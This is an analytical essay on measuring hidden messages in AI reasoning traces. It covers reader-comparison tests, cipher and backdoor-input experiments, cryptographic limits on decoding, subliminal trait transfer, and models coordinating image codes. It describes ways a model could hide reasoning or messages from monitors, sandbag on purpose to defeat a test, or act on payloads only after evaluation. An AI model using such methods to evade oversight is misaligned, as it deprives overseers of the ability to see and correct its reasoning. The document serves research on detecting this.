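The 0.37 is higher than one might expect. If the traces used all four words equally often, and the Sentinel guessed whenever the final state was "East" or "West", it would gain only about half of 0.52, or 0.26. It probably worked out some of the unfamiliar words from context. Missing two codewords can also hurt a Sentinel much more. The gap was 0.70 when the Sun-and-Moon model was the Receiver and the untrained model was the Sentinel. Anwar and colleagues conclude that testers have to measure a Sentinel's strength, because the number of codewords it lacks does not predict it.

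It is also unclear how much information the untrained Sentinel had about the convention. The evaluation prompt has a slot for a short description of the trace's style, and the description for Sun-and-Moon traces includes both codewords and the fact that they replace heads and tails. If the Sentinel was given that description, it lacked practice with the convention more than knowledge of it.

The researchers also used the gap to train a paraphraser to reword the four-codeword traces, rewarding it for a smaller gap and penalising it if the Receiver's answers got worse. The normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. The Sentinel's gain rose from 0.035 to 0.480 while the Receiver's stayed at about 0.51, so the paraphraser had made the traces readable without removing the information. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the Receiver's answers left the gap at 0.91.

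### Ciphers of increasing strength

Anwar and colleagues tested whether the gap grows with the amount of concealment by hiding controlled amounts of text. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote ordinary traces for GSM8K (school mathematics), a mostly mathematical and scientific part of MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions), and the coin puzzle. One copy of the model, the Receiver, always saw the original trace. Another copy, the Sentinel, saw a version in which each word had a fixed chance of being written in a simple letter-substitution cipher.

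These are the normalised gaps, calculated from the published gains:

| Chance that a word is in cipher | Coin puzzle | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The gap rises smoothly on all three tasks, but the same amount of cipher hides much more on some than on others. A coin trace repeats its state at every step, so a few readable words may be enough to recover the answer, while a solution to a mathematics problem has less repetition.

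A fully ciphered trace lowered the Sentinel's accuracy on GSM8K to 27.6%, from 32.2% with no trace. Anwar and colleagues count this as zero usable information, because a sensible reader could have ignored the trace.

The experiment confirms that the measure works when the tester controls what is hidden. It does not show that the measure would detect a model hiding its own reasoning, because the Receiver in this experiment never had to read the cipher.

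### Recovering a secret input

The secret-recovery experiment is more realistic because the encoder writes the cipher itself. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 2,000 to 6,000 traces written in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model then had to solve programming problems while secretly inserting a backdoor, a flaw that activates only on one particular input. Its trace discussed both the program and the secret input. The readers had to recover that input, and the researchers dropped any trace that contained it word for word.

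Anwar and colleagues report that the gap increases steadily with training, but their detailed results are less consistent. The table gives the gain in recovery rate, in percentage points, for the fine-tuned Receiver and two of the four Sentinels.

| Training traces | Receiver's gain | GPT-4.1's gain | GPT-5's gain | Normalised gap, GPT-4.1 | Normalised gap, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 32.5 | −0.11 | 0.32 |
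| 3,000 | 81.4 | 73.6 | 42.1 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 4,000 | 88.5 | 81.5 | 44.5 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 5,000 | 86.7 | 77.7 | 30.3 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 6,000 | 23.5 | 18.8 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The largest normalised gaps come from the row where the Receiver does worst. Between 5,000 and 6,000 training traces, the difference between the Receiver and GPT-4.1 shrinks from 9.0 to 4.7 points, but the normalised gap doubles because the Receiver's gain collapses. For another Sentinel, GPT-5-mini, the normalised gap falls from 0.55 to 0.35 over the same step. The sample may also be tiny, since every recovery rate at 6,000 matches what one would get from a total of 17 traces across the experiment's five runs, with the Receiver recovering the secret from 4 of them.

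The gap alone cannot explain why the Receiver got worse. The model may have stopped putting the secret in the trace when encoding, or it may have lost the ability to extract it when decoding. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for leaving this ambiguity. It proposes checking the text for the message with a deterministic program, separately from testing the decoder, and comparing different decoders on the same text. Anwar and colleagues chose the cipher themselves, so a program that reversed it could have shown whether the secret was still present.

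GPT-5 often returned an empty answer when given the ciphered text, even when the prompt explicitly presented the task as decoding. Anwar and colleagues suspect that safety training makes it refuse such text. A Sentinel that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that cannot read the text, so part of GPT-5's gap probably comes from refusals. Testers using this method should report empty answers separately.

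GPT-4.1 may have done well for the opposite reason. Anwar and colleagues suggest that it shares some habits with its fine-tuned version. But the cipher left numbers unchanged, and the secret inputs were mostly numbers. In the published example, GPT-4.1 found the right input, and its stated reason was that the trace mentioned it explicitly several times. Dropping traces that contain an exact copy of the secret would miss copies that differ slightly in spacing or punctuation. The small gap for GPT-4.1 is therefore weak evidence that it could read the cipher.

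### One trace, two variables

Readable numbers were also the basis of a deliberate test by Anwar and colleagues, who enciphered the words of mathematical traces and left the numbers alone. Before enciphering, they inserted a remark into a random half of the traces, such as a statement that the model knew it was being tested. In some trials the readers had to give the answer to the problem, and in others they had to say whether the trace mentioned being tested.

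With every word of the MMLU-Pro traces in cipher, the Receiver's accuracy on the answers rose by 26.6 points and the Sentinel's by 24.1, a normalised gap of only 0.09, so the answers remained almost fully readable to the Sentinel. The same cipher completely hid the remark about testing from the Sentinel, which gained nothing while the Receiver gained 37.1 points, a gap of 1.

In the graded-cipher experiment, the researchers had to turn every number into words first, or the gap would have stayed below about 0.15 on the mathematical tasks even with every word in cipher. A person looking at a trace with enciphered words but ordinary digits would see mostly gibberish and probably call it well hidden, but a model that needs only the answer could still get it from the trace.

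A tester therefore has to decide in advance what might be hidden, and needs correct labels for scoring. If the tester asks the wrong question, the gap can be zero however much the text conceals. Anwar and colleagues prove that no finite list of questions fully solves this problem, because someone can always construct an encrypted payload that is unrelated to every question and produces a gap of zero on all of them. Such a payload would not help the Receiver with any question on the list, though, and adding questions can only reduce what goes undetected. Anwar and colleagues recommend choosing questions based on specific threats, such as whether the trace reveals how to bypass a safety check.

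They see this dependence as partly an advantage. A watermark that identifies a text's source may carry many hidden bits but produce no gap, because those bits do not help with the task, whereas one hidden bit that changes an important decision can produce a large gap.

### Effects that appear only later

To use the method, the tester must also be able to intercept the text, replay it to both readers, and score their responses safely, before anything irreversible happens. The hidden content must affect those responses during the test. Anwar and colleagues argue that reasoning traces generally meet these conditions, since testers can replay them to any model and run the resulting actions in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

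The condition about timing is the hardest to guarantee. A Receiver might act on a message only weeks later, or only in circumstances that the test leaves out. Anwar and colleagues construct an example with a target Y, which is 0 or 1, and a random bit W that is available when the model is in use but not during the test. The encoder sends an encrypted bit S, which is 0 if Y and W match and 1 if they differ. During the test, even a Receiver that decrypts S learns nothing about Y, because S is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Y is, so the gap is zero. Once the Receiver sees W, it can combine it with S to recover Y every time, while a Sentinel without the key cannot.

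In practice, W might be something on a website that an agent visits, or a model's awareness of whether it is being evaluated. Testers can reduce the problem by making the test as close to real use as possible, but agents with web access encounter much that a test cannot reproduce.

### Choosing the Sentinel

A Sentinel that is weaker than the Receiver can raise or lower the gap. In the graded-cipher experiment, Anwar and colleagues also tried the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the Sentinel. On GSM8K with no cipher, the trace raised the Receiver's accuracy by 58.8 points. It raised the Sentinel's by 77.9 points, because the small model could solve few of the problems alone but easily copy an answer from a worked solution. The gap was therefore −19.1 points.

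A negative gap like this can cancel out the effect of real concealment. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the gap was still −2.5 points with the small Sentinel but +5.2 with the Sentinel matched to the Receiver, so a tester who had only the small model would have missed the cipher.

A Sentinel that is bad at reading ordinary text can cause the opposite error, a gap where there is no hidden message. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the text is a noisy measurement of a value that is 0 or 1. A competent reader is right about 69% of the time, while a Sentinel that always answers 1 is right half the time, which leaves a gap of 19 percentage points. Anwar and colleagues suggest using several Sentinels of different ability, since a gap that persists with strong ones is better evidence of a code.

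Unfamiliar text can have the same effect on a capable model. In an experiment connected to their criticism of the distillation test, the researchers trained models to hide a decisive fact in summaries of loan applications, using six codes. All six produced a gap, from 27 to 52 points, including two that hid the signal in the meaning of the summary. The largest gap came from a code that used capital or lower-case headings. The style of those summaries lowered the Sentinel's accuracy to 47.8%, from 68.2% on ordinary ones. Asking it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding raised its accuracy to 65.2% and cut the gap from about 52 points to 35, so about a third of the original gap had come from poor prompting.

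A similar correction could matter for any trace as odd as o3's. The Sentinel is less familiar with the encoder's style than the encoder is, so it might do worse even if the odd words mean nothing. Giving the Sentinel more time to think can also narrow the gap. A tester should therefore try hard to help the Sentinel before treating its disadvantage as evidence of a code.

### A Receiver that deliberately underperforms

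The method also assumes that the Receiver does its best, but a model suspected of hiding its reasoning might not. If the four-codeword model in the coin experiment had deliberately limited its gain to 0.37, the gap against the Sun-and-Moon Sentinel would have been zero. Anwar and colleagues list this behavior, called sandbagging, as a limitation. They add that it is getting easier because models are getting better at noticing when they are being evaluated.

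They reply that this test is harder to cheat than most. A Receiver that ignored its trace entirely would look suspicious, so to cheat it must do roughly as well as the Sentinel, which requires knowing how good the Sentinel is. The tester can keep the Sentinel's identity secret or use several Sentinels at once. The tester can also add methods for drawing out a model's full ability and checks for consistency between runs.

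This helps most when the Sentinel's performance is hard to predict. But in many traces, the Receiver could read the plain meaning, ignore the code and answer honestly from what remained. It would then perform much like a Sentinel of similar ability, even without information about the particular model. This strategy would work better the more closely the two readers matched. None of the experiments includes a Receiver that uses it.

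A partial check is possible when the payload is the answer to the encoder's original problem. The tester already knows how often the encoder got the answer right just after writing its traces. If the same model often fails to give the right answer when it rereads those traces, it may be withholding the answer, although the new prompt could also cause the failures. The check does not work for a secret that the encoder never had to reveal, such as the input that triggers a backdoor, because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

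## The view that a failed decoding shows very little

A failed decoding means little if the decoder had no real chance of success, and cryptographers have proved that some codes give no decoder a real chance without the right key. Decoders can also miss signals that nobody designed. In research on subliminal learning, a model picked up another model's traits from apparently unrelated text, but models prompted to look for the signal in that text failed to find it.

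### A payload that no decoder can recover

Suppose the payload is a single bit, M, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The encoder and the intended reader also share a key, K, the result of a fair coin flip that nobody else has seen. As in Anwar and colleagues' example of a delayed message, the text displays a bit that is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they differ. Calling that bit X gives four equally likely cases:

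| Payload M | Key K | Bit in the text X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the text shows 0 or 1, the payload is 0 in one case and 1 in the other. A decoder that sees X but not K is therefore right exactly half the time on average, whatever rule it follows, while a reader who knows K gets M right every time. A larger model, a better prompt or unlimited computing power would not help the decoder, because the text and the payload are statistically independent.

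The encoder needs a new key for each text. If it reuses K, anyone who learns the payload of one text can compare that payload with X, work out K and read all the other texts. In principle, a fine-tuned decoder would need only one labelled example to do this. A fresh key must be as long as the payload, so practical schemes for long payloads stretch a short key with a pseudorandom function, a keyed rule whose outputs look random to anyone with realistic computing power who lacks the key.

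### What the security proofs guarantee

In the one-bit example, the encoder still has to show X somewhere, and a stray bit might look suspicious. The aim of steganographic security is to hide that bit.

Christian Cachin gave the standard definition of perfectly secure steganography in 1998, and *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues, 2022) restates it. The definition compares the distribution of ordinary texts, C, with the distribution of texts that carry a message, S, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. A scheme is perfectly secure if KL(C, S) = 0, which is true only if the two distributions are identical. No person or machine can then tell from the text alone whether it carries a message, however much computing power they have. The definition covers only passive readers,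 so an overseer who rewords every text might still destroy the message without detecting it.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved that a scheme meets this standard exactly when it is a coupling. A coupling pairs hidden strings with ordinary texts so that, averaged over the hidden strings, each text turns up as often as it would without a hidden message. They tested their construction on GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model), an audio model and an image model. The measured divergence was about the size of computer rounding error, many orders of magnitude smaller than that of three earlier methods. According to *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), the construction sometimes gets bits wrong, and it needs so much computation with a full vocabulary that it is hard to use.

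Perfect security in Cachin's sense hides the existence of a message, but not necessarily its content. If the message is already a random string, an encoder can hide it without a key and still produce text with exactly the ordinary distribution. A decoder that knows the scheme can then read the message, so a decoding test with planted random secrets can succeed against a perfectly secure scheme that has no key. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues avoid this by first combining the message with a key, as in the one-bit example.

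Hopper and colleagues define security as a game against a warden with limited computing power. The warden can sample as much ordinary text as it likes. It then chooses messages, receives either texts that hide them or ordinary texts, and has to guess which it received. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "hidden" in the two cases. Hopper and colleagues prove that, if pseudorandom functions exist, a keyed scheme can keep this advantage negligible for any source of text with enough variety. A warden that did better could use the same method to break the pseudorandom function.

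This result also limits what a decoder can achieve. Suppose a decoder recovers payloads with accuracy a, when blind guessing would succeed with probability c. A warden could choose payloads at random, run the decoder on the texts it receives, and answer "hidden" whenever the decoder's guess matches. That happens with probability a for texts that hide the payload and probability c for ordinary texts, so the warden's advantage is a − c. If no warden can have an advantage greater than ε, then

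a ≤ c + ε.

With 16 possible values and an ε of one in a million, no decoder within a stated limit on computing time and number of examples could identify the value correctly more than 6.2501% of the time. This ceiling applies to fine-tuned decoders as well as prompted ones, because the warden chooses the messages and so can collect labelled examples.

*Undetectable Steganography for Language Models* (Zamir, 2024) gives such a guarantee for a language model's responses. Without the key, nobody can distinguish responses that hide a payload from the model's usual ones, and the payload does not make the writing worse.

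If a decoder cannot tell traces with a payload from empty ones, it is equally likely to find nothing in either. A tester who thought there was a 10% chance of a payload before the decoding failed should still think so afterwards.

Hopper and colleagues assume in their proofs that the encoder can draw fresh samples from the source of ordinary text and rewind that source at will. They call this the weakest point of their constructions. A human writer may not be able to do this, but a language model fits the assumption much better because a program can run the model again from any point.

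### Where two copies of a model would get a key

A keyed scheme works only if the intended reader has the key. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume that the sender and receiver exchanged it over a secure channel beforehand. In their experiments, a separate program chose each token using the model's probabilities. To do this unaided in its own reasoning trace, a model would have to calculate the keyed choices inside its network and then make sure that sampling produced the right tokens. That looks far beyond the models Schulz and colleagues tested, which needed fine-tuning to learn much simpler steganographic reasoning on most tasks.

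A model that hides reasoning for its own later use also has few places to keep a key. At each step, a model of the usual design works from its weights and the tokens so far, so a copy with the same weights and tokens can recompute everything the model had stored internally. The key therefore has to be in the weights, the context, or outside memory that the model can read.

The key to a hidden message might be a customer number in the prompt or a phrase from an earlier document. A fresh model often does not see this material, so it may lack the key. With natural traces, where the tester has planted nothing, it makes sense to give at least one decoder the full context.

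A key in the model's weights could hide a payload from a different model, such as a trusted monitor, but any fresh copy of the encoder would have the key needed to decode it. The tester would still have to get that copy to use the key, which may be difficult if the copy does not recognise the task or will not cooperate.

Separate agents have more options, since a person could give both the same secret or they could exchange one in a conversation that nobody monitors. They may not need to share a secret in advance. Von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* shows that parties who have never met can exchange hidden messages without an observer detecting them, provided the observer has limited computing power. Language-model agents would probably have to run such a protocol as code, so a developer might find the program or a private key in their logs. Copies of the same model might instead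 choose the same convention that uses no key, without communicating, but then a decoder might guess it too.

The cryptographic argument therefore shows that a failed decoding does not rule out a hidden message. It is a much weaker reason to expect a keyed code in an ordinary reasoning trace, because cryptographers, not models, devised all these schemes. Keyed codes are a more realistic risk with agents that can run code and communicate out of the developer's sight.

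### Traits carried by lists of numbers

Subliminal learning requires neither a key nor a plan. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure they used to replicate it:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love a certain animal, then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
2. The researchers discard any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 examples.
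3. A "student" model fine-tunes on those examples without seeing the instruction.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the student named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterward, though no training example mentioned an animal.

Reasoning traces can also carry traits. The news site The Decoder describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a misaligned teacher model (one whose behaviour conflicted with its developers' intentions) wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers filtered the text strictly and kept only correct solutions, but a student model trained on the remaining text still picked up some of the teacher's bad behaviour.

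Cloud and colleagues also looked for the traits without training a student. They used AI classifiers and in-context learning, which means putting the examples in a model's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Neither method found the traits reliably. This is the most important result for decoding tests, because a prompted model read the text and missed information that clearly affected a model trained on it.

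The teacher was not instructed to pass anything on, and the student was only learning to predict numbers, so this should not be treated as secret communication. The student also picked up a general tendency spread over thousands of examples, whereas an overseer usually wants to know about a particular fact or calculation in one trace. Subliminal learning shows that a prompted reader can miss information about the model that wrote a text, but not that a model can hide the steps of its reasoning in that text.

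### Why the same starting weights help

Students usually acquired the trait only if they came from the same model as the teacher. The Decoder reports that numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not on Qwen2.5. It attributes this to a shared architecture, but Cloud and colleagues' theory concerns the narrower case of a student that starts from the same initial weights as the teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theorem: under suitable conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

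A simple case shows why. Let the teacher and student start with identical weights, and let the teacher acquire its trait in one small training step, d. Write J for the matrix that describes how small changes in the weights affect the model's outputs on the unrelated prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its own step is proportional to JᵀJd. Multiplying the two steps together as vectors gives

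d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so for small steps the student never moves against the teacher's step, d. It moves partly in the same direction unless the trait left the outputs unchanged. Since d gave the teacher its trait, moving that way tends to give the student the trait as well. With different starting weights, the student's J differs from the teacher's, so the result is no longer a square and could be positive or negative.

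Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the one-step proof is an idealisation, because real training takes many steps. They argue that part of the alignment survives over those steps. Their network classifies handwritten digits and has some extra outputs that the teacher is never trained on. A student trained to match only those extra outputs, on images of random noise, still recognises digits much better than chance. A digit classifier cannot intend to send a message, so this is further evidence that the effect does not require intention.

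### How far the effect extends

Tang and colleagues found transfer between language models that did not share initial weights, although Li and colleagues call shared initial weights a strict prerequisite. Tang and colleagues trained students on number lists from teachers biased toward an animal, and compared them with control students trained on lists from unbiased teachers. The table gives results for Pythia, a family of small open models, and for pairs that combine a Pythia model with one from another family, OLMo. The last column gives the median increase in the probability that a student names the teacher's animal. It counts only students that beat every control, so it overstates the usual gain.

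| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer between different models does occur in these experiments, but it is weak. The strongest cases in Pythia often needed so much training that the student got worse at ordinary language. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models for three animals. Results may differ for ordinary prose, which is closer to a reasoning trace. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that natural-language text can carry traits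 between architectures, and that Cloud and colleagues may have mostly failed to find such transfer because they used numbers.

The effect also depends on how the student trains. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called rank. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8 and preferences for eagles at rank 64, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that training all the weights usually produced no transfer, but that penalizing large weight changes often restored it. Tang and colleagues got transfer in a Pythia model when they trained all its weights, so the effect is not just an artifact of LoRA.

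Small changes in the prompt can matter even more. Nief and colleagues trained one of their Qwen students with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt. A tester who used only the default prompt would have concluded that the numbers carried no hidden information.

Tang and colleagues made artificial lists by drawing each number independently, according to how often it came first in the biased teacher's lists. These lists kept 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, compared with 5 to 36% in OLMo. Simple counting could therefore reveal that a biased Pythia model's lists were unusual, although the counts alone would not reveal which animal it preferred. In larger chat models, earlier researchers found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, which suggests that their order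 mattered.

The amount of detail that can pass this way seems limited. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that the usual method, which sets the teacher's bias with a prompt, worked in only one of four models and failed to transmit the more complex statement "AI is superior to humans". The effect is therefore a worrying way for broad traits to spread, but a poor model of how someone would hide a detailed plan.

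### Training a matching decoder

Developers can respond to this objection by training a copy of the encoder's base model, which they have, on the encoder's traces, as Anthropic does in its distillation test. This is a good answer for subliminal signals, because a student that acquires the trait is a successful decoder. The student doesn't need labelled examples. The tester trains it on the raw text, asks it questions, and compares its answers with those of a control student trained on text from an unbiased model.

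The tester still has to ask about the right trait and, given Nief and colleagues' results, should try several prompts and training settings before accepting a null result. The matching model may also be a poor student, since Tang and colleagues found that the ability to transmit a preference and the ability to acquire one develop separately. One early checkpoint of Pythia-160M taught later checkpoints more effectively than it taught a copy of itself. So a weak result with the matching model does not rule out a stronger effect on another model.

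Testing the encoder itself for the trait would often be easier. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) suggests that this may still work when inspecting the text does not. Student models trained on faithful paraphrases acquired the paraphrasing model's preferences. A preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 when the text contradicted the preference. Testing the encoder avoids having to find such a signal in its text, and outside evaluators may have to rely on it because they often lack the base model and transfer to other models is weaker.

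Training a matching decoder helps much less against a keyed code. If each text uses a fresh key that the decoder lacks, its accuracy on a one-bit message stays at 50% even after a million labelled examples. Decoding is more likely to work if the key is in the encoder's weights, but if the encoder acquired the key during later training, the base model will not have it, and the tester needs a copy of the finished encoder. If the key is in the context, the tester needs to give the decoder that context, and further training may be unnecessary.

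The comparison of two readers that Anwar and colleagues propose can in principle catch even a perfectly secure message. If a trace held hidden hints for passing difficult software tests, for example, a model that could read them would pass more often. In the one-bit example, a Receiver with K would improve from 50% to 100% after seeing the text, while a Sentinel without K would stay at 50%, a steganographic gap of 50 percentage points. But the tester has to run a Receiver that has K. If the tester replays the text to a fresh copy without K, both readers stay at 50% and the measured gap is zero.

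## Whether models agree on a code without communicating

Without a shared key, an encoder can still send a message by choosing a convention that the decoder is likely to think of too. But anyone who thinks the same way can also read the message, so an overseer should find this kind of code much easier to break than one that relies on a shared key. How much easier depends mainly on whether the decoder knows something that the overseer doesn't.

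### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied coordination without communication in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a time or place and could not contact each other. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He also asked 42 people to call heads or tails to match a partner they could not consult, and 36 said heads. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin flips.

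Heads is a focal point because each person expects the other to choose it, even though it is no better an answer than tails. They may expect this only because heads comes first in the phrase "heads or tails".

Machine-learning researchers study a similar problem called zero-shot coordination, in which separately trained agents have to cooperate the first time they meet. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated it in 2020 with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two agents that train together can settle on any of the nine and score 1 every time. If one of them is then paired with an agent from another training run, which settled on its own arbitrary lever, they match about 1 time in 9. Both would do better to pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one that separately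 trained agents can single out.

Language models have more shared information to help them coordinate than the lever players, because they are trained on much the same books and websites. Those texts include the order of the alphabet, Morse code, and messages spelled out by the first letters of successive lines. These are obvious starting points for encoding a sentence so that another model can read it but people can't.

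### How often two models would match

Suppose an encoder chooses among three conventions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a decoder independently chooses one in the same way. They match with probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

The decoder can do better by always choosing the most common convention, which succeeds 50% of the time. If it may try two conventions, it can include the right one 80% of the time, and if it may try all three, it always does.

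An overseer, or auditor, can do the same. Let pᵢ be the probability that the encoder uses convention i, and qᵢ the probability that its partner tries that convention. If the two choose independently, they match with probability

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … ≤ the largest pᵢ,

because a weighted average of the p values cannot be greater than the largest of them. So if each gets one try, a partner with no private information can never do better, on average, than an auditor who knows the encoder's favourite convention. The same holds for any equal number of tries, provided the auditor knows which conventions the encoder uses most.

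An auditor who can run the encoder's model can find the conventions it favours by repeatedly asking fresh copies how they would hide a message. The auditor can also tell a copy that it is the intended reader and let it try to decode the text. The encoder could choose a less obvious convention, but then its partner would also guess wrong more often. If the encoder picked at random from 1,000 equally likely conventions, a partner with one guess would succeed 0.1% of the time.

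### Knowing when the decoding is right

Trying several conventions helps only if the decoder can recognise the right result. This is easy when the hidden message is a sentence. Random strings of letters and spaces carry log2(27) ≈ 4.75 bits per character, while English carries perhaps 1.5 because it is so predictable. If a wrong convention turns a 40-character message into random characters, the result will look like English about once in 2^(40 × 3.25) = 2^130 attempts. A decoder could therefore try billions of conventions and still trust the first one that produced a sentence.

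Short payloads are much harder. If the payload is one of 16 values, each of the three conventions in the example returns a legitimate value, and nothing in the text shows which is right. The decoder's best policy is to trust the most common convention. It will be right half the time because the encoder used that convention, and occasionally by coincidence, for a total of

0.5 + 0.5 × 1/16 ≈ 53%.

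Many of the payloads that matter in reasoning traces are of this kind, such as a yes-or-no judgement or which of five cups hides a ball.

A tester can avoid this problem by using many texts with known payloads, but a wrong convention may still fit them by chance. Suppose 10 texts each hide one known bit, and the tester tries 1,000 conventions. A wrong convention fits all 10 texts with probability 1/1,024, so on average about one of the 1,000 will fit by chance. With 30 texts, the probability that any of the wrong conventions fits falls to about one in a million. A tester who tries many conventions and keeps the best fit should therefore check it on texts not used in the search.

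### Fifty messages in fifty pictures

*How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?* (Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of coordination with pictures instead of text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 draws by writing SVG, a format that specifies the shape, position and colour of every object, so the model controls each detail of the image.

The researchers gave Fable 50 short messages and told it to hide each one in an image, without saying how. They then showed each image to a second instance of Fable in a new session, without the SVG code or any description of the method. The second instance had to state whether the image contained a message and, if so, what it was. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as both encoder and decoder.

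| Encoder | Decoder | Messages recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.1, new session | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 | 42 of 50 (84%) |

The French technology site Clubic gives all three counts, and *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the first two. The Austrian newspaper Heute leaves out the 39 and reports Fable's 42 without making clear that the images were Astra's, so the coverage can seem contradictory. Nobody could guess a whole phrase without the picture, so the baseline is practically zero.

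Fable mostly used one kind of code. In 33 of the 50 images, it drew a row of similar objects whose heights represented letters, and 23 of those images were night skylines. The other 17 used tilt, Morse code, colour or patterns of lit and unlit objects. Clubic reports that codes based on height usually survived the screenshot, while codes based on colour were mostly lost. Some of the second instance's 11 failures may therefore have been caused by image damage rather than difficulty guessing the code.

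### Decoders that work out the rule

A shared preference for certain kinds of code cannot explain these results. If the second Fable instance had ignored the image and picked one of the five kinds of code at the encoder's rates, it would have picked the right kind only 46 to 52% of the time, depending on how the other 17 images divide, and it would still have had to work out the details. It recovered 78% of the messages.

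Astra's results show even more clearly that a model can read a kind of code it would not choose itself. According to Clubic, Astra never used height when given Fable's instructions. It preferred Morse code, which it used in 18 images, and it also hid messages in the first letters of names shown in the picture. Yet it recovered 44 of Fable's messages. At most 17 of those could have come from images that didn't use height, so Astra must have read at least 27 of Fable's 33 height images.

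The decoders used Python code to measure the objects in an image and look for a single rule that fitted them. In one picture, stars over a mountain lake encoded a 40-character phrase. The decoder found that the stars' vertical positions were all multiples of the same number, which suggested a scale with one step per letter. This pattern is easy to find by measuring, though a person would probably see an ordinary night sky. If the rule then produces a readable phrase, that confirms it.

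An auditor's position is better than the matching calculation suggests. The auditor's model doesn't need to choose the same code as the encoder if the code leaves a regular pattern and the decoded payload is recognisable. Dellinger points out that the models invented no new form of encoding, so an auditor could begin with codes that people already know. The same decoding ability would help two agents from different companies exchange messages without prior arrangement, although an auditor with either model should be able to read them too.

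Anwar and colleagues' comparison of two readers gives a useful way to describe the result. Take Fable as the Receiver and Astra as the Sentinel. With a baseline of zero, the normalised gap for Fable's images is

1 − 0.88 ÷ 0.78 ≈ −0.13.

By this measure, the messages were not hidden from Astra at all, though a person might not be able to detect them. The negative sign means little, because even if Astra recovered every message that Fable did and five more, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time.

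The result applies only to models that know there may be a message to decode. Clubic reports that the decoder's instructions told it to assume nothing, but the question itself suggested there might be a message. Dellinger mentions a user who needed leading prompts to get Fable and Astra to notice the message in the stars, so an auditor who only asks a model to describe an image might miss the message.

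The medium also matters, because an encoder can move a star or change the height of a building without spoiling the picture, while in prose each word has to fit the grammar and the argument. Fable could also reason at length before drawing. A model hiding something in its own reasoning trace has no earlier private space in which to plan the code, and it has to keep solving the problem as it writes. Since the researchers supplied the messages, the experiment shows steganographic messaging, not reasoning inside a hidden format. It is good evidence that current models can work out each other's conventions, but only weak evidence about what they could hide in a trace.

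### Whether a model reads its own codes best

If models have preferences that other models don't share, a copy of the encoder should have an advantage in decoding its messages. The images provide little sign of this. To separate such an advantage from general skill at encoding and decoding, we can compare the average score when each model reads its own images with the average when each reads the other's. When each reads the other's, the average is (44 + 42)/2 = 43. When each reads its own, the average is (39 + x)/2, where x is the number of its own messages that Astra would recover. Even if Astra recovered all 50, this average would be 44.5, so the own-model advantage could be at most 1.5 images out of 50. If Astra recovered fewer than 47, the advantage would be negative.

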